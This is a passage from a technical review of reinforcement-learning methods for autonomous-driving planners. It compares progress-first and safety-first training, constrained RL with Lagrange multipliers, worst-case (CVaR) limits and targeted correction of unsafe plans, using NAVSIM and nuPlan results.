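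GRPO's division by the standard deviation may contribute to this, though nobody has tested it here. After imitation, *ReCogDrive* passed the collision check in 98.3% of scenes and the road check in 95.1%. In most scenes, all eight plans from such a planner are probably safe and differ mainly in progress. GRPO then magnifies those differences until they count about as much as a crash does in other scenes.

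Using PDMS as a reward doesn't always have this effect. *ReCogDrive* also used it, and its road score rose from 95.1 to 97.8 while its collision score barely changed. RL improved Ma and colleagues' final planner, but in two designs they rejected, it lowered PDMS from 85.7 to 83.7 and from 85.1 to 84.2. Both of those designs trained the car's position and heading together instead of in turn.

### Why progress first can work

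GRPO can only reinforce plans that the planner samples. If 5% of the plans for a scene are both fast and safe, the chance that a group of eight samples includes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If the share is 20%, the chance is 83%. Training for progress first makes fast plans more common, so the safety stage samples more of them and can reinforce those that are safe. Training for safety first explores only near the slow starting point, where plans that are both fast and safe are rare.

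The progress stage must not run too long, however. If all eight plans fail the safety gate, they all get a planning reward of zero, so the reward can't be used to rank them. The researchers therefore stopped the progress stage once EP levelled off, which took three epochs (passes through the training scenes) for AutoDrive-P³. Two epochs of safety training followed.

In one example scene, the imitation-trained planner brakes too much behind a truck and has an EP of 0.79. After the progress stage, it drives much farther but unsafely. After the safety stage, it keeps a safe gap to the truck and has an EP of 1. The researchers chose this scene as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

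The reference model also changes between the stages. The progress stage uses the imitation-trained planner, and the safety stage uses the faster planner that the progress stage produced. As a result, the penalty no longer pulls the car back towards its original speed during the safety stage, which the researchers consider important for keeping the gains in progress.

Their mathematical argument for it is weaker than it looks. If κ is the average divergence between the planner after the safety stage and the reference model, then average progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, can fall by at most √(κ/2). But the same limit applies to changes in every other score on that scale. The TTC score rose by 10.7 points in the safety stage, so √(κ/2) must have been at least 0.107. The guarantee therefore allowed EP to fall by 10.7 points or more, whereas it rose by 0.1.

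The endpoint reward may explain more. It gives full marks if the plan ends less than 20 units from the human's endpoint, measured as the sum of the forward and sideways distances. It then drops by 0.2 for every further 10 units and reaches zero at 60. If the units are metres, as in NAVSIM's trajectories, this is very lenient. A human driving at 10 metres per second covers 40 metres in four seconds, so a plan that covers anything between 20 and 60 metres on the same path gets full marks. A car that stays still also gets full marks if the human covers less than 20 metres.

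The safety reward therefore favors almost no particular speed. EP went from 81.7 to 81.5 when safety training began with the slow planner, and from 88.8 to 88.9 when it began with the fast one. Training seems to have preserved the planner's existing speed. Finding out how much the reference model contributes would require repeating the safety stage from the fast planner with the slow one as the reference.

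A safety reward that does depend on speed costs progress. The researchers tried three versions of the safety stage, with different checks in the reward:

| Checks in the safety reward | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 98.5 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 91.5 |
| Road and collisions | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |
| Road, collisions and time-to-collision | 98.7 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 86.9 | 91.2 |

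Adding the time-to-collision check lowered EP by 2 points, probably because slowing down is an easy way to stay farther from a crash. The researchers regard this as overcautious and leave the check out. But that judgement relies on PDMS, which equates a collision with about nine seconds of lost driving. Over 100 scenes, or 400 seconds, the check reduces progress by about eight seconds and prevents about 0.2 violations, so about 40 seconds are lost for each violation prevented. This figure is very rough because the table reports results to only one decimal place. Still, a developer who would give up a minute to prevent a collision might well keep the check.

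### What remains of the trade-off

Training for progress and then safety clearly beats two of the other recipes. It is safer and makes more progress than training for both together, and it matches the progress of progress-only training with far fewer violations. But it is less safe than safety-only training. Its collision score is 98.6 against 99.1, so it loses about 50% more points to collisions, and it does slightly worse on staying on the road and on time-to-collision.

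Over 100 scenes, choosing the safety-only planner instead would prevent about 0.9 collisions or road departures and add a delay of about 30 seconds (7.4% of 400 seconds), which is roughly half a minute per violation prevented. Most developers would accept that delay if these were real collisions, so the planner with the highest PDMS is not necessarily the one to choose. Run-then-Walk reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

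Safety-only training gives up more progress than its low collision rate requires. The safety-only planner has a collision score of 99.1 and an EP of 81.5. The original AutoDrive-P³ has the same collision score and an EP of 84.8 in its detailed mode, where it writes out its reasoning. DriveWorld-VLA, another camera-based planner in the comparison, also has the same collision score, with a better road score of 98.2 and an EP of 85.9. Both do slightly worse than the safety-only planner on time-to-collision.

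The five-way comparison also doesn't show what happens if a developer uses exactly the same two rewards in the opposite order. Its scores for "safety, then progress" are identical to those Ye and colleagues published for the original AutoDrive-P³ in fast mode. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* says that this planner started with strict safety constraints and gradually relaxed them, but Ye and colleagues describe a planning reward that combines closeness to the human path with PDMS, and mention no such schedule.

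The original planner also trained for longer, with ten epochs of RL against five for the Run-then-Walk version, which makes the Run-then-Walk result more impressive. But the progress-only scores come from the planner after its three-epoch progress stage. Since the researchers say it starts to correct its safety late in training, two more epochs on PDMS might have recovered some of the loss. A fair test would train both orders, and PDMS alone, for the same number of epochs and repeat each run several times.

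Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Run-then-Walk raised the original planner's PDMS by 1.6 points and its EP by 5.2, while three training runs of one planner in *NAVSIM* differed by 1.1 and 1.2 points. Differences of less than a point deserve more suspicion. Ma and colleagues found a PDMS difference of 0.8 points between their planner and another, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 1.7.

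### Results with a second planner and harder tests

The researchers also applied the method to *ReCogDrive*, which generates trajectories from random noise instead of writing them as text. The progress stage took five epochs because the model started with a lower EP, about 80. The safety stage lasted one epoch and used a learning rate a hundred times lower, so each update changed the network much less.

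| *ReCogDrive* | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RL | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.9 | 86.5 | 90.6 |
| Progress, then safety | 98.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 85.9 | 91.0 |

Here the method improved safety and slightly reduced progress, the opposite of its effect on AutoDrive-P³. The original *ReCogDrive* was already fast, so there was less progress to gain. The PDMS gain is small, at 0.4 points. The scores given for the original version are also higher than those in *ReCogDrive* itself, which reports an EP of 83.5 and a PDMS of 89.6. The one-point difference in PDMS is unexplained and is larger than the gain from the new training.

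Both planners also improved on navhard, NAVSIM's two-stage test. The overall score rose from 29.3 to 31.3 for AutoDrive-P³ and from 26.5 to 28.2 for ReCogDrive. AutoDrive-P³ gained more than 5 points of EP in each stage. Its road score, a safety measure, fell from 88.7 to 86.9 in the first stage but rose from 68.3 to 72.1 in the second.

Its successive plans also became less consistent. Extended comfort, which measures this consistency, fell from 68.4 to 61.8 in the first stage and from 62.4 to 52.0 in the second. For *ReCogDrive* it rose by a few points in both stages but remained very low. With progress-first training, added caution may therefore reduce progress less but comfort more, at least for some planners.

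Both planners learned from NAVSIM's non-reactive simulator, which is another reason for caution. A planner there can pull out in front of a car without learning whether the driver would brake or swerve. Some of the extra progress could depend on other cars not reacting, especially since the new AutoDrive-P³ covers more distance than human drivers do. There seems to be no independent replication yet, and the most useful one would be a closed-loop test with reacting traffic.

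### Other schedules

*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) also shifts from progress towards safety during training. It gradually reduces the simulated cars' progress reward to zero while increasing the penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The early reward helps the cars learn how to reach their goals, and the penalties dominate later.

Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, trained a planner from scratch in the CARLA simulator. Over five stages, they lengthened the routes from 10–20 metres to 100–150 metres and changed the reward weights:

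| Reward term | Weight in the first stage | Weight in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the destination | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Following the route | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Suitable speed for the bends | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Smooth control | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Traffic lights | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The planner reached its destination in all 20 test drives of the last stage. In a separate test, success fell to 55% when Saleem and Kim switched off both the changing weights and the lengthening routes, and switching off either one also lowered it. This suggests that the order of training matters for a planner that is just starting to learn. The results are weaker evidence about caution in traffic, because the simulated towns had no other vehicles or pedestrians. Each result also comes from a single training run.

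Their planner also ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met in the final tests (35%). The reward did not include traffic lights until the third stage. This late start may not have caused the failures, but the result suggests that a planner can learn to reach its destination without fully learning a rule introduced later. A developer who trains for progress first should therefore test each rule separately at the end, even if the total score has risen.

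Ma and colleagues followed something closer to the opposite order. They trained their position network on PDMS first and then added the progress bonus, but the bonus gained almost nothing. Their corrections could move a point by at most 5 metres forwards or backwards and 3 metres sideways, so the planner had less freedom to learn to drive much faster.

### Doing both in one stage

A schedule may be unnecessary if progress can never make up for a violation in the reward. *RefineDrive* (2026) gives every plan a graded safety score, based on its margins and on how late any violation occurs. Only plans that pass all the hard safety checks also get a bonus and a reward for progress. A safe plan therefore always scores higher than an unsafe one, and among safe plans, faster driving still raises the score. The graded score also helps when every plan in a group is unsafe, because a plan that crashes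 late scores higher than one that crashes at once, whereas Run-then-Walk's safety gate would give both zero.

*OWMDrive* (2026) changes the advantage instead of the reward. Any plan that collides or leaves the road gets the same fixed negative advantage, regardless of how the other plans in its group score. Safe plans keep their usual advantage if it is positive and get zero if it is negative. This prevents a wide spread of rewards from weakening the penalty for a crash. But in the example with the parked car, waiting would get zero in the all-safe group instead of −1.61. Training would no longer discourage waiting directly, and it would become less likely only as better plans became more likely.

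Neither method seems to have been tested against Run-then-Walk on the same planner. Before starting RL, a developer can get some indication of which to try by sampling eight plans per scene from the imitation-trained planner. If, for most scenes, the eight include a plan that is safe and clearly faster than the planner's usual choice, a one-stage reward can reinforce it. If such plans are rare, the planner first has to learn to produce them, and a short progress stage is worth trying.

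## Setting a limit on violations

In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer states how many violations are acceptable, and the training program looks for the penalty that achieves this.

### The constrained problem

Let J_R(π) be the average reward that a planner π earns per drive, J_C(π) the average cost of its violations, and d the budget for that cost. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

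*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes motorway driving in this form, with a reward that covers efficiency and comfort and a cost that covers violations such as collisions and lane departures.

The usual method combines the two parts into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of cost and can't be negative. The program improves the planner for the current λ, measures its cost, and then updates the multiplier:

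λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C(π) − d)).

The penalty rises while the planner is over budget and falls while it is under, at a rate set by the step size η. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that this leads to the solution of the original problem under a regularity condition. Roughly, at least one planner must stay strictly within the budget, which a planner that keeps the car parked normally does.

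### The multiplier as a price

Suppose a planner can drive in three ways. Progress is the distance it covers as a percentage of the human driver's distance. The violation rate is the number of violations per 1,000 scenes, and its limit is 8. The last three columns show progress minus λ times the violation rate.

| Behaviour | Progress | Cost | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
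| Cautious | 70 | 5 | 60 | 45 | −5 |
| Assertive | 90 | 12 | 66 | 30 | −90 |

Cautious driving leaves 3 units of the budget unused, and assertive driving exceeds it by 4. The best solution is to drive assertively in 3/7 of the scenes and cautiously in the rest. This uses the full budget of 8 and gives a progress of 78.6.

Each extra unit of budget would let the planner replace some cautious driving with assertive driving and gain 20/7, or about 2.9, points of progress. This is also the value of λ at the solution, so the multiplier measures how much progress the planner gives up for each unit the budget is tightened. If a scene lasts four seconds, 20/7% of the driving time in 1,000 scenes is about 114 seconds. Without the developer having to choose a figure, the budget therefore equates one violation with nearly two minutes of driving, compared with about nine seconds for a collision in PDMS.

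The progress lost per violation avoided depends on the limit. With a limit of 3, the planner has to stop in two fifths of the scenes, progress falls to 42, and the loss rises to 14 points, or more than nine minutes, per violation avoided. With a limit of 12 or more, the loss is zero. A developer who sees the multiplier climb during training can tell that the loss is growing.

No fixed penalty reliably produces the best mixture. The planner drives assertively if the penalty is below 2.9, cautiously if it is between 2.9 and 14, and not at all if it is above 14. A developer who must stay within the budget would have to settle for progress of 70.

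### Why training overshoots

Suppose η is 1 and the planner switches immediately to whichever behaviour is best for the current multiplier. The multiplier starts at 0, goes to 4, 1, 5, 2, 6 and 3, and then returns to 0. Of the seven planners in this cycle, three drive assertively and four cautiously, which is exactly the best mixture. But the developer has to pick one planner for the car, and that planner will be either 50% over the budget or slower than necessary.

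A real planner takes many updates to change its behaviour, which makes the swings larger. If it is still driving assertively after four updates, the multiplier has risen by 4 each time and stands at 16, which makes stopping the best behaviour. The multiplier will fall again once the car stops, but by then the planner may have lost much of its driving skill. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier would have reached only 1.6.

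*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes overshoot and oscillation as inherent in this kind of update. It proposes adjusting the multiplier with a controller that also reacts to the current cost and to how fast the cost is changing. This adds more settings to tune, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark with simulated robots, warns that setting them too high can make the multiplier oscillate again. A high starting value for the multiplier makes early training safer but can keep the robot from completing its task.

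*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports a similar problem with automated cars that follow a given trajectory. Initial multipliers between 4 and 6 made one planner follow its trajectory less well without making it significantly safer, although each result comes from a single random seed.

A cap on the multiplier can prevent the worst overshoot. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and sets the cap at the last value before the reward drops to 75% or less of its level without a penalty. In the toy example, that test would give a cap of 10, which still allows cautious driving. But the planner could then never meet a budget below 5, because that requires a multiplier of 14.

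GRPO, which compares several plans for one scene, causes a further difficulty. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) scores each plan 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the average score is the violation rate. If the penalty is subtracted from the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the multiplier affects the standard deviation too. When one plan in eight crashes and the penalty is large, the crash has an advantage of about −2.65 however much the multiplier rises. A higher multiplier then mostly shrinks the differences in advantage that come from progress among the seven safe plans, so the planner learns less about which of them is faster.

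Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. They report that this kept planners closer to the limits, with equal or better task performance, in a grid world, on a driving benchmark and in mathematical reasoning. The multiplier no longer measures exactly how much reward is lost by tightening a limit, because its units depend on how much the plans in each group differ.

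### One budget for different places

A budget on the average says nothing about where the violations happen. Suppose half of the scenes are on a clear street and half are beside the double-parked van, again with a budget of 8:

| Scene | Behaviour | Progress | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear street | Slow | 88 | 0 |
| Clear street | Normal | 90 | 1 |
| Beside the van | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Beside the van | Squeeze past | 60 | 16 |

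Squeezing past the van gains 3.75 points of progress per unit of cost, while normal driving on the clear street gains only 2. A planner with an average budget therefore does best by squeezing past the van every time, which uses up the whole budget, and driving slowly on the clear street. This makes it twice as dangerous as the limit allows beside the van and needlessly slow where there is little danger.

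With a limit of 8 in each place, the planner drives normally on the clear street and squeezes past the van half the time. The multiplier is then 0 on the street and 3.75 beside the van. The separate limits remove unnecessary caution, but average progress falls from 74 to 60 because they also rule out risks that the average budget allowed.

Real driving has too many situations to give each its own multiplier, so researchers train a second network that outputs a multiplier for the current situation. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) explain that zero means the situation is safe, a moderate value means the car is at the limit, and a value that keeps growing means the car can't meet the limit from there.

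*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of multiplier at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. The other cars yielded according to priority rules. A drive counted as frozen if the car ran out of time because it had made too little progress.

| Training | Reached destination | Frozen | Violation | Average speed |
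|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 8.5 m/s |
| Limit with one multiplier | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 7.6 m/s |
| Limit with a multiplier network | 64.4% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 6.6 m/s |

The limit with one multiplier prevented about nine violations per 100 drives, but the car froze in nearly ten more. The limit mostly replaced crashes with standstills, and the car reached its destination no more often than before. The multiplier network did worse on every measure, except that in denser traffic it had slightly fewer violations than the single multiplier (22.3% against 23.1%). In that traffic, the car froze in 21.6% of drives with the network, against 9.4% with the single multiplier. The success rates had standard deviations of 10 to 18 points, so these results don't prove that the network is worse, but it didn't remove the excess caution.

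One reason may be that multiplier networks are hard to train. In *GUARD* (2023), another robot benchmark, such a network led to higher costs than a single multiplier. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that results with a multiplier network, including those in a driving simulator, depended heavily on how fast the multiplier changed. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two explanations. A network that raises the multiplier at a hazard also tends to raise it in safe places nearby. And once the planner avoids a hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it, so the network may lower the multiplier there again.

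Zhang and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately, while the multiplier is still adjusting. They also calculated what the multiplier should be in each situation and trained the multiplier network to reproduce that value, instead of pushing it up or down after each violation. In tests on eight robot tasks, with five training runs each, the older multiplier network oscillated strongly. The new one was much steadier and had the best combination of reward and safety among the methods they compared.

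The new network's multipliers also made physical sense, because the zone of high multipliers around each obstacle grew with the robot's speed and braking distance. The older network rated almost everywhere as dangerous at high speed, which would make a car slow down unnecessarily. These robots don't have to negotiate with other drivers, so the new network still needs to be tested in traffic.

Setting a limit during training also doesn't guarantee safe driving afterwards. Fischer and colleagues' planner, trained with a multiplier network, averaged 23.1 m/s and crashed or left the road in 31% of 1,000 simulated motorway drives in light traffic. When they used its plans as the starting point for a conventional optimiser, failures fell to 22% and the average speed rose to 24.6 m/s, so the planner on its own had been slower and less safe than necessary.

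### Limits on the worst cases

An average can also hide rare drives with very high costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a planner with no cost in 90 drives out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but each of those ten drives has a cost of four times the budget. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) captures these drives by averaging only the worst cases. In this example, the CVaR for the worst 10% of drives is 100.

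Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three tasks in which a robot has to find its way around hazards. The worst 10% of runs had safety costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On the easiest task, only one algorithm met the budget on average. It gave up nearly all its progress, earning a reward of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best three, yet its worst runs still had a safety cost of 139, higher than that of any of the three.

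They then tried stricter limits, including limits on CVaR itself. In navigation, the reward fell to nearly zero before the worst runs came within the budget. In tasks where a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, the same kind of tightening worked and kept most of the reward. They attribute the difference to the robots' runs, which were often both safe and successful in the speed-limit tasks but rarely in navigation. Progress-first training rests on a similar idea.

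For driving, the choice of cost matters as much as the choice of risk measure. Suppose a drive has a cost of 1 if the car collides and 0 otherwise. If 1% of drives end in a collision, the average cost is 0.01 over all drives and 0.1 over the worst tenth. As long as fewer than a tenth of drives end in a collision, this CVaR is ten times the collision rate, so limiting it is the same as limiting the average. A CVaR limit adds something only if the cost also reflects severity, such as impact speed.

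Some planners apply CVaR to the reward instead, to do well in their worst outcomes rather than on average. Li and colleagues trained a planner to maximise the average of the worst quarter of its predicted outcomes. Without any safety filter, it broke the rules in 10.1% of drives and froze in 0.1%. A similar planner without this focus on bad outcomes broke the rules in 15.2% and froze in 5.9%. Their speeds were almost the same, at 7.8 and 7.9 m/s, so the greater safety hardly reduced progress. But when Li and colleagues counted only the worst tenth of outcomes, the planner began to treat ordinary situations as dangerous and froze.

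*RiSE-Drive* (2026) uses the same idea to choose between finished plans. It predicts how each plan would turn out in several possible futures and subtracts a penalty for doing badly in the worst of them. Suppose passing the van scores 1 in three futures and 0 in the fourth, while waiting scores 0.7 in all four. Passing has the better average, 0.75, but even a small weight on the worst future makes waiting score higher. The developer has to choose that weight by hand, which is a similar problem to the one with the fixed penalty.

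### Fine-tuning a planner against hostile traffic

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, combined a violation limit with a focus on the worst cases. They started with Plan-R1, an already trained planner, and turned its model of other traffic into an opponent by training one or two vehicles in each scene to obstruct the car as effectively as possible. They then froze the opponent and trained the planner against it.

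They set a limit for each type of violation, such as collisions or leaving the road, and updated a multiplier for each to keep the planner from, for example, escaping an attacker by driving off the road. The limits applied to the average over the attacks, while the rest of the objective gave extra weight to the attack on which the planner did worst relative to its original version. Two further penalties discouraged it from driving worse, or very differently, in normal traffic.

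The planner's total score rose from 77.5 to 80.1 on a set of hard nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic. Nie and colleagues also tested it on hard scenes in which a learned model controlled the other vehicles:

| Traffic | Planner | Progress | Collision score | Comfort | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Before | 87.9 | 89.2 | 99.3 | 75.9 |
| Normal | After | 83.6 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 77.7 |
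| Hostile | Before | 82.8 | 88.2 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| Hostile | After | 79.1 | 91.5 | 96.0 | 74.5 |

The planner collided less but lost about 4 points of progress in both kinds of traffic, and the ride became less comfortable. In normal traffic, the lost progress amounts to 65 seconds over 100 scenes of 15 seconds each. If each point of the collision score stands for one collision, the planner lost about 15 seconds for each collision it avoided. On a real road, avoiding a collision would be well worth a 15-second delay. Nie and colleagues report that progress in normal traffic improved in the planner's own predicted drives, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the loss.

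Focusing on the worst attacks seems to have helped progress. Training on the average attack instead lowered progress in the hard replayed scenes from 90.2 to 86.2 and the time-to-collision score from 82.0 to 78.4. Removing the safeguards for normal driving raised progress in those scenes slightly, to 91.0, but lowered the collision score in ordinary scenes from 98.1 to 96.4. The main comparison doesn't include a version without the violation limits, so their separate effect is unknown.

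### What the developer still has to choose

A developer can set a limit on how many violations are acceptable and let training find the matching penalty, instead of fixing the penalty and so deciding how much progress a violation is worth. A regulator or a passenger can understand and dispute a limit of one violation per 1,000 drives much more easily than a penalty weight of 20.

This works only if the cost counts violations. Li and colleagues set their limit at 0.2, but their cost adds up a penalty for collisions and smaller penalties for driving close to other vehicles or the road edge, so the limit doesn't correspond to any particular number of crashes. The developer still has to decide whether a scraped bumper counts as much as an injured pedestrian, and how to weight progress and comfort within the reward.

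A limit also doesn't reward the planner for being safer than required. In the toy example, a planner that always drives cautiously has a cost of 5, which is below the limit, so the multiplier falls until the planner takes more risks. A developer who would give up some progress for fewer violations even below the limit has to keep a fixed penalty alongside the limit. The developer also has to check progress separately, because a car that hardly drives can meet almost any limit.

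Very low limits are difficult to enforce because violations are rare during training. Suppose the limit is one violation per 1,000 drives, the planner exactly meets it, and the program measures the rate on 256 drives before each update. About 77% of these batches will contain no violation, so the multiplier falls. A batch with a single violation has a rate of 0.39%, nearly four times the limit, so the multiplier jumps. Larger batches or smaller steps reduce this noise, but at one violation per 100,000 drives, even a batch of 10,000 would usually contain none.

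## Correcting only the dangerous plans

A limit on violations doesn't restrict where training changes the planner, so the car may slow down in traffic that it already handled well. Much of that change is unnecessary if the planner fails in only a small share of scenes. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) found that DiffusionDrive, a planner that learned by imitation, had a PDMS of zero in 653 of NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes (5.4%). The car left the road in 448 of these scenes, and in the others it mostly hit another road user. If training could correct only those plans, the car would become safer and drive just as fast as before in the other 94.6% of scenes.

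### Training on pairs of plans

*DriveDPO* attempts this with preference training. Its planner gives each of 8,192 fixed trajectories a probability, and the car follows the most likely one. Before any preference training, the network learns to match a target that combines human driving with safety rules. The paper writes the target with logarithms, but it simplifies to

target probability ∝ PDMS × e^(−0.1·D),

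where D is the distance between a trajectory and the human driver's, calculated over all eight points together.

In the earlier example, a human driver passes a parked car with 80 centimetres to spare. A plan that runs 85 centimetres closer to the car and one that runs 85 centimetres farther away both have a D of about 2.4 metres, which multiplies their target by 0.79. But the closer plan hits the car, so its PDMS and target probability are zero.

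The human part of the target also controls speed. If the human drove at 10 metres per second, a plan 10% slower has a D of about 7 metres, which halves its target probability, while the lost progress lowers its PDMS by only about 4%. With the rules alone, EP rose from 84.0 to 85.9, but the collision score (NC) fell from 97.9 to 95.3 and the time-to-collision score (TTC) fell from 93.6 to 88.7. Staying close to human driving therefore kept the planner from becoming too aggressive.

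Preference training then works as follows:

1. The program samples 1,024 trajectories from the planner for one scene.
2. It takes the one with the highest target probability as the preferred plan.
3. Among those with a PDMS below 0.3, it takes the one closest to the human path as the rejected plan.
4. It adjusts the network to favour the preferred plan over the rejected one.

Even a stationary car has a PDMS of about 0.58, so the program never rejects a plan merely for being slow. Nearly all rejected plans cause a collision or leave the road, which makes it harder for the network to learn that slower is better.

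The adjustment uses a loss called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ).

π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the planner currently assigns to the preferred and the rejected plan, and π₀ is the probabilities from a frozen earlier version. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. When training starts, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred plan and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket is log 4 and the loss falls to 0.63.

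This loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two plans, so the loss can fall even when both plans become less likely, as long as the rejected plan's likelihood drops more. *DriveDPO* limits this drift by penalizing the planner for moving away from its earlier version, and continues the original training at the same time.

| Preference training | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
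| None | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Highest-scoring plan against lowest-scoring plan | 98.4 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| Rejects the unsafe plan closest to the preferred plan | 98.1 | 98.2 | 94.2 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| Rejects the unsafe plan closest to the human path | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

With the last method, all three safety measures improved, EP rose by 0.3 points, and comfort hardly changed (100.0 before, 99.9 after). With the simplest pairs, EP fell by half a point. The choice of pairs seems to matter, but differences in EP this small can also come from the random seed. The planner drove in the Bench2Drive simulation only after preference training, so there is no closed-loop comparison of before and after.

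### Replacing a plan before the car follows it

Sural and Rajkumar started from DiffusionDrive and added three penalties to its imitation training:

- for leaving the road, the share of the plan's points that lie outside the drivable area;
- for collisions, the amount by which the distance to another road user falls short of a threshold, averaged over all points and road users;
- for discomfort, the amount by which jerk exceeds a threshold.

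A plan that stays on the road, keeps its distance and moves smoothly gets no penalty, so only the imitation part of the training affects it. How much ordinary driving avoids the penalty depends on the distance threshold, because a large threshold would penalise every close pass in a narrow street.

The second part of the method runs while the car drives. The program takes the planner's best plan and generates variations by changing the heading or speed by 5%, or by shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores all of them using a map and the predicted movements of other road users, and picks the safest.

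| | DiffusionDrive | *DriveSafer* |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a PDMS of zero | 653 | 340 |
| – car leaves the road | 448 | 154 |
| – other reasons | 205 | 186 |
| NC | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| TTC | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| EP | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| PDMS | 88.1 | 90.3 |

The number of zero scores fell by 48%, almost entirely because the planner left the road less often. Failures for other reasons fell by only 19.

Sural and Rajkumar don't report how much of this came from training and how much from replacing bad plans. Replacement could explain the pattern, because the program checks the plan against an accurate map of the road, much as NAVSIM does when it scores the plan, but has only predictions of where other road users will be. The road penalty in training could also explain it.

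Small variations cannot explain at least one of the paper's examples, in which the old planner hits pedestrians on a crossing and the new one stops for them. Reducing speed by 5% would only shorten a 40-metre plan to 38 metres, so the stop must have come from the training or from the planner's second or third choice.

Testing the old and new networks, each with and without replacement, would separate the effect of training from that of replacement. Sural and Rajkumar published results only for the old network without replacement and the new one with it. The difference matters to developers because replacement needs a good map and an exact position whenever the car drives, while training needs them only beforehand.

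### Where the extra progress comes from

The safety method raised EP by 2.2 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* that NAVSIM sets EP to zero whenever a plan has an NC or DAC of zero. Every plan that no longer crashes therefore raises average EP, even if the car drives no faster in any scene.

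For *DriveSafer*, one can check this by dividing EP by the share of scenes that don't score zero:

- before: 82.2 / 0.946 = 86.9;
- after: 84.4 / 0.972 = 86.8.

Plans without a serious violation made the same progress on average before and after the correction, so the rescued plans can explain the whole gain. The car became neither faster nor noticeably slower in the scenes it already handled, which is the purpose of a targeted correction. This comparison is only approximate, because the second average includes the rescued scenes, which may be harder than the others.

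*DriveDPO* does slightly worse on this check. It doesn't report how many scenes scored zero, but its NC and DAC scores limit the possible number. Progress in the remaining scenes fell from 88.2 to 87.3 if no plan both hit something and left the road, or from 86.3 to 85.9 if every plan that hit something also left the road. Either the corrected plans are slow, or preference training made the planner a little slower elsewhere. The paper's illustrations show the trained planner braking earlier.

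Some older results need the same correction. Reinforcement learning raised *ReCogDrive*'s ego progress (EP) by 2.4 points, but its drivable area compliance (DAC) also rose by 2.7 points, so most or all of the gain in progress may have come from plans that no longer left the road.

Chen and colleagues also found that these zeros can mislead a planner during training. Their network predicts a separate score for each aspect of a plan, including progress. Training on the zeros would teach it that fast but unsafe plans make no progress, so they train the progress prediction only on plans that pass the safety checks. They then fine-tune the planner with individual good and bad examples instead of pairs, and draw both from the quarter of plans closest to the human path. PDMS rose from 88.3 to 89.6, but they don't report EP before fine-tuning.

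The nuPlan benchmark avoids the problem because its progress score doesn't drop to zero when the car collides. *Plan-R1*, which uses nuPlan, is therefore a useful comparison. After imitation learning, nearly 80% of its groups of sampled plans contained no safety violation. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would weaken the influence of the groups that did, so *Plan-R1* divides by a fixed number instead.

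| Training | Collision score | TTC | Progress | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.8 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 85.6 |
| Standard GRPO | 93.9 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 88.7 |
| GRPO with a fixed divisor | 97.3 | 95.0 | 91.9 | 91.2 |

Focusing training on the dangerous groups made the planner clearly safer than it was after imitation learning, with no loss of progress. Standard GRPO gained 2.5 points of progress that this approach did not, but it collided more often than the original imitation-trained planner.

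### Holding ordinary driving in place

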